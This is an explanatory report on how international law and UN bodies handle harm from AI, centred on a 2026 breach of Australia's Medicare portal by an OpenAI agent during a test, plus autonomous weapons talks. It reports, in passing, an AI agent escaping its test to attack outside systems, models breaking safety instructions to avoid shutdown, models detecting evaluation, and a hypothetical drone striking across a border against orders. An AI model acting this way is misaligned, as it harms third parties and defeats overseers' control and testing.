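The law is fairly clear about whose conduct a state answers for. A state answers for its own organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, and for private bodies it has empowered to carry out public functions. It also answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It does not answer for a company merely because the company has its nationality, even if it could have regulated the company more strictly.

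The ICJ set a high standard for control in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought over American support for the contra rebels. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, but the judges found that it had not had effective control of the operations in which they allegedly committed abuses, so the abuses could not be attributed to it. OpenAI's agent was working on a company test, and there is no public evidence that American officials ordered it or knew of it. On these facts, the agent's actions cannot be attributed to the United States either.

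A government can also make private conduct its own by adopting it. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the ICJ held that the occupation had become an act of the Iranian state. For the Medicare breach to become an act of the American state, the US government would have to embrace it as its own. Publicly defending OpenAI would probably not be enough.

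Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in. No international court has decided whether the lack of an instruction matters, but it probably matters less than it seems to. Software is not a legal person, so a tribunal would most likely treat the agent's actions as those of whoever ran it. Otherwise a government could escape responsibility for an operation by having an AI agent carry it out.

### The duty to prevent harm from private activities

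Even when a company's conduct does not count as the state's own, the state may have breached its duty of due diligence, which is to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from harming other states. Two old cases did much to establish this duty.

From the 1920s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed in 1935 to pay 350,000 dollars for the damage up to 1932 and to let a tribunal deal with the rest. The arbitrators awarded another 78,000 dollars in 1938. In their final award, in 1941, they held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. They also limited the smelter's emissions and required it to keep instruments running to measure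 them.

The Trail Smelter award is the classic authority for the idea that a state must control dangerous private industry. It is less helpful on what counts as reasonable care, because Canada had already agreed to take responsibility for the damage and nobody had to prove that its government had been negligent. The arbitrators had to decide how much harm the fumes had done and how to prevent more.

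The Corfu Channel case arose in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court inferred this knowledge from Albania's close watch on the channel. It based the ruling partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania refused to pay the roughly £844,000 that the court ordered, and Britain received two million dollars only in the 1990s, under a settlement.

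States disagree about whether the same duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber acts from their territory, but only as a voluntary norm. Britain argued in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to support a binding rule specific to cyberspace. France and several other European governments say the duty already applies there.

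If it does apply, Australia would still struggle to show that the United States broke it in June 2026. A state can take every reasonable step and still fail to prevent the harm. The US government apparently did not know about the agent, and OpenAI itself seems to have discovered the breach only in August. The damage was also far less serious than the injury in Trail Smelter. Information Age reported that Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

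Another such incident would be harder to excuse, because American officials have known since July that an AI agent can escape a test and attack other people's systems. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which deals with deep-sea mining under the law of the sea, advised that due diligence requires more care for riskier activities and can become stricter as knowledge improves. By analogy, a government that did nothing after several breaches would look negligent. It is harder to say what that government should have done, because states have no common standard for containing AI agents during tests. Arbitrators would probably look at what careful companies and regulators were already doing, which may not be very demanding.

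### Who holds the evidence?

Services Australia checked OpenAI's account against its own server logs. But OpenAI held the records of what its team had asked the agent to do and what the agent had tried. Australian officials did not clearly understand the agent's actions until the company gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted in October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

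An independent investigation would be a large undertaking. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than half a million US dollars a day. A tribunal's own experts would probably still have to trust the company to find the right logs.

In the Corfu Channel case, the judges let Britain rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of its waters. Australia could ask for similar treatment if the United States refused to obtain OpenAI's records. The analogy is imperfect because the records belong to a company and the government may never have seen them. But American authorities can compel a company to produce documents, and a tribunal might reasonably draw conclusions if they did not try.

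The Corfu judges also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission. Britain had defended the sweep partly as a way to secure evidence. A government that broke into a foreign AI company's servers to find out what an agent had done could face the same objection.

### Which court could hear the case, and what could it order?

Australia has accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the mid-1980s, during its dispute with Nicaragua. Under the Budapest Convention, a dispute can go to arbitration or the ICJ only if both parties agree. Australia and the United States also have a free trade agreement with dispute panels, but those deal with trade obligations. As the law stands, Australia would need new consent from the United States before any of these bodies could rule on the Medicare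 breach.

An Australian criminal court would not need American consent to try OpenAI. Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken Australian law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police later said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. A prosecution might well have failed, because hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and the company says it did not intend what its models did.

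The basic law on remedies is settled. If a tribunal did have jurisdiction and found against the United States, the United States would have to stop the wrongful act if it was continuing, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances required them, and make full reparation. Reparation means restoring the earlier situation, paying for losses that can be given a financial value, or acknowledging the wrong, often with an apology. Australia could probably claim the costs of the forensic investigation and repairs, although it would have had to replace a vulnerable portal anyway.

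Within weeks, OpenAI offered technical information and apologised publicly to Australians, which is much of what an international tribunal could have ordered in a case with so little damage. Australia did not get compensation or a binding promise that nothing similar would happen again.

### A military drone that kills across a border

In a hypothetical case with a more obvious wrong, an army fighting insurgents in its own border region launches a drone that chooses its own targets. The software selects a truck across the border, and the strike kills six civilians. The two countries are at peace, and the commander had ordered the drone to stay on the home side.

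Attribution is much easier when a country's armed forces use the AI system. Armed forces are an organ of the state, and a state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. This rule is settled for soldiers, but no international court has applied it to a weapon that chose its own target. Still, there is no good reason to hold a state less responsible for a drone that strays than for a pilot who does, since its armed forces decided to use the drone.

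The government might plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event or irresistible force makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. The defence is narrow and is not available to a state that took on the risk of the event. A tribunal would probably reject it if the army had known that the software could misidentify vehicles or lose track of the border. The neighbour could base its claim on the violation of its territory, so it would not have to prove the more difficult claim that force used by mistake breaks the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

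Getting the case before a tribunal is no easier than in the Medicare case. The army's government may never have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, or may have accepted it but excluded military matters.

Iran faced this problem after 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The American inquiry found that the ship's computerised combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. The accident is also evidence that having a person in the control room is not enough to prevent such mistakes.

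Iran sued the United States at the ICJ in May 1989, relying mainly on the dispute clauses of two civil aviation treaties. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, but the two governments settled in February 1996 before the judges ruled on this. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, as part of a wider settlement worth $131.8 million. It did not admit legal responsibility.

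The families waited more than seven years, and the court never decided whether the attack was lawful. But the treaty clauses gave Iran a case that the United States had to answer, which probably helped bring about the settlement. The neighbour in the drone case could not use those aviation treaties, because the drone hit a truck.

### What strict liability would change

Australia's claim fails largely because the agent belonged to a private company and the United States had no obvious reason to foresee what it would do. Under strict liability, neither point would necessarily matter, because a strictly liable party has to pay for the damage an activity causes, however careful it was.

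The clearest example between states is the Space Liability Convention of 1972. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground, and a state counts as a launching state if a private company launches from its territory. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up, claimed roughly six million from the Soviet Union, and in 1981 accepted three million in a settlement in which the Soviet Union did not admit liability.

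No tribunal ruled on the Cosmos claim, so it remained unclear whether the convention covers clean-up costs. The convention defines damage mainly as death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. A similar treaty on AI would have to specify whether damage includes stolen data, lost services and the cost of an investigation. If the drafters copied the convention's definition, Australia might recover very little for the Medicare breach.

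Such a treaty would remove the argument over whether a government had supervised its companies properly. The claimant would still have to prove that a particular AI system caused the damage and find a forum to hear the claim. Even the space convention provides only for a claims commission whose decisions are recommendations unless both states agree to be bound.

Applying the model to AI faces serious objections. A satellite has a launch site and usually an entry in a register, whereas an AI agent might use a model developed in one country, modified in a second, and run by a customer in a third on servers in a fourth. A treaty could make the operator's home state liable, but that would encourage operators to move to countries that had not joined. Making the developer's state liable would leave a few countries paying for misuse they could not prevent, which would give them good reason not to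 join.

Liability could also discourage companies and governments from disclosing incidents that the victim might never discover. A treaty could reduce this risk by lowering the payment when those responsible report an incident promptly and raising it when they conceal one. The victim may also have been careless. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. Under the space convention, a launching state can escape liability to the extent that the claimant's gross negligence caused the damage, and an AI treaty would probably need a similar rule.

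The hardest objection to answer about strict liability is that no government could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so the prospect of paying compensation adds little to the reasons a government already has for avoiding one. Strict liability suits accidents that are costly but small enough for a government to pay for.

For those accidents, making companies liable may be more realistic. The oil pollution treaties make a ship's owner liable without proof of fault up to a limit, require insurance for larger cargoes of oil, and provide a fund for damage above the limit. In 2006 the International Law Commission recommended that states make operators of hazardous activities liable for cross-border damage without proof of fault. States have not turned those principles into a general treaty, which suggests that a similar treaty for AI would also take a long time.

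### Who responded to the incidents of 2026?

Almost all of the formal response to the Medicare breach came from Australia. Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a taskforce with help from the country's signals intelligence agency. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* (2026), the taskforce would examine whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. The investigation would also look into why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A parliamentary committee questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

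Late in the year the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. The review also recommended a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm, Information Age reports. The offence is close to the due diligence standard in international law, except that the duty would fall on the company and an Australian court could enforce it.

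International bodies gave governments a place to discuss the breach but did not investigate it. Albanese raised it in his speech to the UN General Assembly. On 21 September, Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of the most capable AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. Hugging Face's co-founder spoke at the Security Council's September briefing, and the United States and China agreed that month on a channel for AI incidents.

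OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, so other governments may have grievances too. No state is publicly known to have brought an international claim over them. This would be unsurprising even if there were a forum for such claims, because Australia is a close American ally, the damage was small, and the company was cooperating by the time the government understood what had happened. No government formally claimed compensation from the Soviet Union even after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which did far more harm by spreading radioactive fallout across Europe.

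## What has the United Nations set up for AI, and what can each body decide?

The General Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind states, however large the majority behind them. When Albanese raised the Medicare breach there in September 2026, the Assembly could at most have made a recommendation. It does have the final say over much of the UN's internal business, such as the budget, new bodies and many appointments, and it has used these powers to set up a scientific panel and a regular conference on AI.

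Drafts usually go first to one of the Assembly's six main committees, where every member has a vote, and then to the full Assembly. Many pass "by consensus", which here means only that no government asked for a vote. A government may dislike much of a text that it allows to pass this way.

If the Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can issue binding orders, impose sanctions or authorise force. Such a decision needs nine votes and no veto. The Council has mostly used this power on particular countries and conflicts, but in 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. No parliament had to ratify it. The Council could lawfully do something similar for AI if it decided that some use of AI threatened peace. Several governments objected in 2004 that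 fifteen states were legislating for all the others, and they would probably object to a similar resolution on AI.

The Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention, offer good offices in a dispute, and gather experts, but can't order a state to do anything. António Guterres, who holds the post until the end of 2026, appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and its proposals did much to shape the UN's later work on AI.

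### From the resolutions of 2024 to Resolution 79/325

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted under United States leadership, by consensus on 21 March 2024. Among other things, the Assembly asked governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China's resolution, in July, was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The two rivals supported each other's resolutions, which was easier because neither was binding or covered military AI.

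In September 2024 the advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body had examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, had no part in any of them. Mills argues in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026) that China is now exploiting this gap. The advisers' recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund. They considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

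Later that month world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that committed them to creating the panel and the dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details, and eleven months later, on 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which established both. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, presents the consensus behind the resolution as a sign of broad international support, though that consensus lasted less than six months.

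### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, whom Guterres recommended from more than 2,600 candidates. When their names came before the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. More than seventy member states did not vote.

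The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", but two American scientists sit on the Panel. China and Germany also have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, had a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

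Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They must publish a yearly summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects when they see a need. The summary has to be "policy-relevant" without telling governments what to do. The mandate does not give the Panel the power to inspect laboratories or demand companies' records.

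Resolution 79/325 also limits the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". This is a serious restriction, because the same AI model can often serve a company and an army. The Panel can assess a model's ability to find flaws in software, for example, but not how armed forces might use that ability in a war. The drone strike on Zaporizhzhia is also outside its mandate. Governments handle such questions in separate talks on military AI.

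The Panel's funding is another weak point. Its secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. Nobody has shown that these donors influenced the findings, but because the Panel depends on so few donors, it could lose much of its income quickly.

### What the Panel's first report found

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published on 1 July, concludes that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. According to one study it cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

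The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Companies largely design the tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share.

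The Panel also found that few countries take part in building advanced AI. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government without that expertise cannot tell whether a limit proposed in a future treaty is reasonable or whether anyone is keeping to it.

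The Panel said it could not reach firm conclusions on several questions. It thought that AI was making biological weapons progressively easier to develop, but that the size of the risk remained poorly understood. The evidence on jobs is conflicting. One study found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

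The report's main weakness is its dependence on what others have made public. The Medicare breach happened less than two weeks before publication, but the Panel could not have known about it because OpenAI itself had apparently not noticed it yet. The text also shows signs of haste. The summary starts a statistic about new kinds of jobs in 1945, while a later chapter starts it in 1940 and makes clear that it covers only the United States. The error is trivial, but a government that wanted to discredit the Panel would look for errors like this.

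### How the Panel differs from the climate panel

Governments appoint the members of the AI Panel but have no vote on its text. The forty members approve it themselves by "broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every point. Governments have more say in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. They are members of the IPCC, and their delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists before approving it.

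Line-by-line approval is slow, and it lets governments remove material they dislike. In 2014 they cut figures grouping emissions by countries' income from an IPCC summary, although the figures stayed in the full report. But a government that has approved a summary finds it awkward to dismiss the science in later negotiations. The AI Panel's findings do not go through this approval, so the United States can ignore them without contradicting anything it has agreed to.

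The AI Panel works much faster than the IPCC, which takes between five and eight years to complete a full assessment. The AI Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report less than four months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty online meetings. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026).

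Faster assessments are probably worth the loss of government approval. If the capabilities of AI agents really double every few months, an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would mostly describe systems no longer in use. But the Panel has to earn trust in some other way. In February the British delegate urged its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Doing so would be an easy way to answer future accusations of bias.

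### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The Panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Resolution 79/325 created the Dialogue so that governments and others could discuss cooperation and share what has worked. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains that the Dialogue's mandate emphasises development and closing digital divides between and within countries. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules.

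More than 3,000 people took part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries and over sixty ministers, according to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy (*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). Its four themes were AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights (United Nations, 2026).

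The Dialogue's main product was a summary by its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Persistent gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so poorer countries need sustained investment and help.
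- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

Probably no government would object strongly to the first three. None of the four covers testing the most capable models or keeping control of them, although safety was one of the themes and the Panel had just warned about both. The summary does not commit anyone to anything, because it is the chairs' own account of the discussion and governments did not negotiate it.

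The meeting was still useful to many delegations, because countries outside the smaller AI groups could question the Panel's scientists and hear other governments' plans. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* welcomed the Dialogue as a beginning and recommended changes to make the second session, in New York in May 2027, more inclusive and effective.

### The Security Council's meetings on AI

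The Council first discussed the risks of AI in July 2023. According to Arab News, China wanted to keep AI from turning into a "runaway horse", while the American concern was that governments might use it for censorship and repression. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired another meeting in December 2024.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a third Security Council meeting on AI in September 2025, partly about what role the Council might play. Members disagreed about whether governance should be central or left to individual countries, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. None of the three meetings led to a resolution on AI.

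At the meeting of 23 September 2026, the heads of companies that build advanced AI asked governments to help manage it. The news agency dpa-AFX (2026) reports their proposals.

Amodei, of Anthropic, made the most specific proposals. He suggested that the Council create narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted it to help build evaluation systems that keep pace with AI, and to set global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

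Delangue, of Hugging Face, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. His own company had publicly disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. He thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would hold powerful AI while everyone else went without. As part of the answer, he recommended open-source models, which Hugging Face is in the business of sharing. The Scientific Panel had been more cautious about open-source models, because nobody can recall a model after its release and users can remove its safeguards.

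Altman, of OpenAI, said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology. Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told Council members that they faced a threat none of them could contain alone. In the press accounts, neither man offered a detailed plan.

Of these ideas, the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons suits the Council best. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons, and Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw private efforts to make them. The Council could build on that resolution by requiring every state to make AI developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons.

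Common testing standards would be harder for the Council to produce, because it has no technical staff to write them and the methods change too quickly for its diplomats to keep up. It could ask a specialised body to write the standards, then urge or require states to use them. Rules on disclosing incidents would need less technical work. A resolution could oblige governments to make companies report serious incidents to the countries affected. Under such a rule, Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach soon after OpenAI recorded it, instead of a month later.

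The American representative on the Council opposed global governance of AI, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and closer cooperation, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews. Either country could veto a binding Council decision.

### The vote on the Russian draft

The Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, but that consensus had broken down fifteen months later, in November 2026, when the Second Committee approved a Russian draft by vote. According to Russia's mission to the UN, the draft's title refers to supporting both bodies. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, India and China voted for it.

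Reports of the 79 to 57 vote differ on the number of abstentions, but the difference does not affect the result. Russian reports, including Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47.

The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. The American objection was consistent with its vote in February, but the EU had welcomed the Panel's appointment then and called for its independence. In November the EU was therefore probably objecting to the draft's contents or sponsors rather than to the Panel. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports that the sharpest disagreements were over sharing technology and development aid. Russia's deputy ambassador, who had an obvious interest in blaming Western countries, accused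 them of using pretexts to delay important decisions.

After the committee approved the draft, it still had to go to the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December. On 2 December, Mills was still reporting only the committee's vote. The same 193 states sit in both bodies, so the result in the full Assembly is likely to be similar.

### Do these bodies only talk?

A fair criticism of the UN's new bodies is that they have produced no binding rule on AI. The Panel may not tell governments what to do, the Dialogue can't adopt rules, and the Council, which could issue orders, has so far only heard speeches on AI. Guterres seemed to accept part of this criticism when he told the Geneva meeting that global participation now had to become "global action", according to ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency.

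Supporters reply that governments need shared findings before they can agree on rules. At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres described the Panel as a way to close the "AI knowledge gap", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The climate panel offers some support for this view. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the UN's framework convention on climate change two years later. Governments struggle to negotiate a limit on something that each side measures differently, and they do not yet agree on how to measure whether an AI agent is under control.

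But global emissions kept rising after 1992. Agreement on the science helped governments write a treaty but did not settle who should bear the cost of cutting emissions. Efforts to govern AI could easily follow the same course, because the countries that lead in AI would give up the most under strict limits.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because by the time policymakers have solid proof of a danger, it may be too late to prevent it. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". The case for waiting for findings before making rules is therefore strongest for rules that depend on measurement, such as a limit on how much independence an AI agent may have. It is much weaker for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, since almost every government already rejects those weapons and the ban would not depend on an exact estimate of the risk.

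## What have states agreed on military AI, and why is there no treaty?

The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue are limited to civilian AI. Governments discuss military AI mainly in Geneva, under the CCW, and in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. They accept that the existing law of war applies to AI, and in September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a description of autonomous weapons. But no government has yet taken on a treaty obligation specific to military AI.

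### The law that already applies

Distinction, proportionality and precautions, the main duties of an attacker under international humanitarian law, are each hard to hand over to software.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Targeting software may recognise a tank or a uniform on camera fairly well. But the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the software may have been trained on few examples of either.

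Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. Software might estimate how many people are inside a building, but the military value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan, which can change within an hour.

Precautions include checking the target, choosing weapons that put civilians at less risk, and calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military, which nobody can do when the attack is by a drone with no radio link.

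These duties fall on people and states, so a commander can lawfully use an autonomous weapon after learning enough about how it will behave in a particular place. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. These guns cause little controversy because few things at sea resemble a missile and civilians are usually far away. A drone that searches a city for targets is much harder to justify.

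Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result or let an outsider check it. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

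### Is the existing law enough?

At a preparatory meeting for the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in September 2026, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing reason for extra restrictions on autonomous weapons and argued that such weapons could reduce war's harm to civilians. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. His statement appears in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

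The United States makes a milder version of this argument. In 2021 it told the CCW parties that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In September 2026 it asked for more work on how existing rules apply and for states to voluntarily share information about their national practice.

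The argument that machines could spare civilians has some merit. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, misread an aircraft that their computer was tracking correctly. A ban on all autonomous weapons might rule out some that make fewer mistakes than frightened people do. But there is little public evidence that the weapons now in use are safer, and the governments that claim they are hold most of the data.

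The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in promoting the Geneva Conventions, wants a treaty. Its main argument, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that the user of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. That makes it difficult to judge whether civilian harm will be excessive. Existing law may therefore forbid many uses of these weapons, but each army decides for itself which ones, and courts are unlikely to correct an army that gets this wrong. Austria warned the September meeting about states interpreting the law differently.

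In 1995 the CCW parties agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before these weapons had spread. The United States, Russia and China all later joined it. General rules against unnecessary suffering already existed, but governments evidently thought a specific ban was worth having. The precedent is limited, though, because armies didn't expect to need blinding lasers nearly as much as they now expect to need autonomous drones.

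### Banning some weapons and restricting others

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest, so states could still use systems such as a ship's missile defences.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people directly. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) proposed that other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a bridge or a petrol station becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use. The rule would forbid an army from sending a drone to find its own target at a petrol station, as Russia apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, even if soldiers were refuelling there.

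The ICRC's proposal would be stricter than present law, which allows attacks on soldiers and on civilian objects that the enemy is using for military purposes. A government can therefore oppose the proposal without wanting to break existing rules.

### Ten years of talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all parties, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which confirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

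At the December 2021 review conference, many governments wanted to go further. Russia, the United States and others resisted, and the conference sent the subject back to the experts. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule, Stern reported.

In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate, by consensus, "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it as delegations commented. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

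Support for using the draft as the basis for negotiations grew quickly. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 40 states in favour at the start of the March 2026 session and more than 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined. By August, 66 of the supporting states were parties to the CCW, about half of its 128 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Under the consensus rule, however, a single objection could still block negotiations.

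### What the experts agreed

On 4 September 2026, the last day of the final session, the chair suspended the deadline and called delegates back at 7.30 pm to finish. They adopted the report by consensus that night.

States' main achievement was a definition, which they call a "characterization". A December 2025 draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2025) covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Some delegations wanted the final text to depend on a system's purpose or main function. The chair explained in a United Nations transcript that the group did not accept this and kept a test based on what the system can do. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by describing a drone as remotely piloted if it also has an autonomous mode.

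The chair also explained that a drone is still an autonomous weapon if soldiers tell it to look for tanks and it selects which tank to attack. If the soldiers pick out a particular group of vehicles themselves, the attack seems to fall outside the definition. This would probably exempt "last-mile" drones, as long as they cannot also select a target on their own.

The rest of the report covers prohibitions, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Several governments regretted what it left out. Austria said that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the lack of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human control. France said the report lacked limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, and legal reviews for modified systems. The United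 States also described these reviews as unfinished work. This gap matters because a software update can change how a drone picks targets without changing its hardware.

Before the report was adopted without a vote, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new law, that even the paragraphs using the word "must" only reflected duties each state already had, and that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey also rejected any reading of the report that would require states to share source code or training data. Other governments could agree to the same paragraphs while hoping for a treaty, because the group had left the legal status of its work open.

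### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments were still far apart at the preparatory meeting a week later. Austria and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument too, but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. France could support negotiations but would accept less. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. The United States said that developing an instrument would take several years, more sessions and perhaps specialist subgroups.

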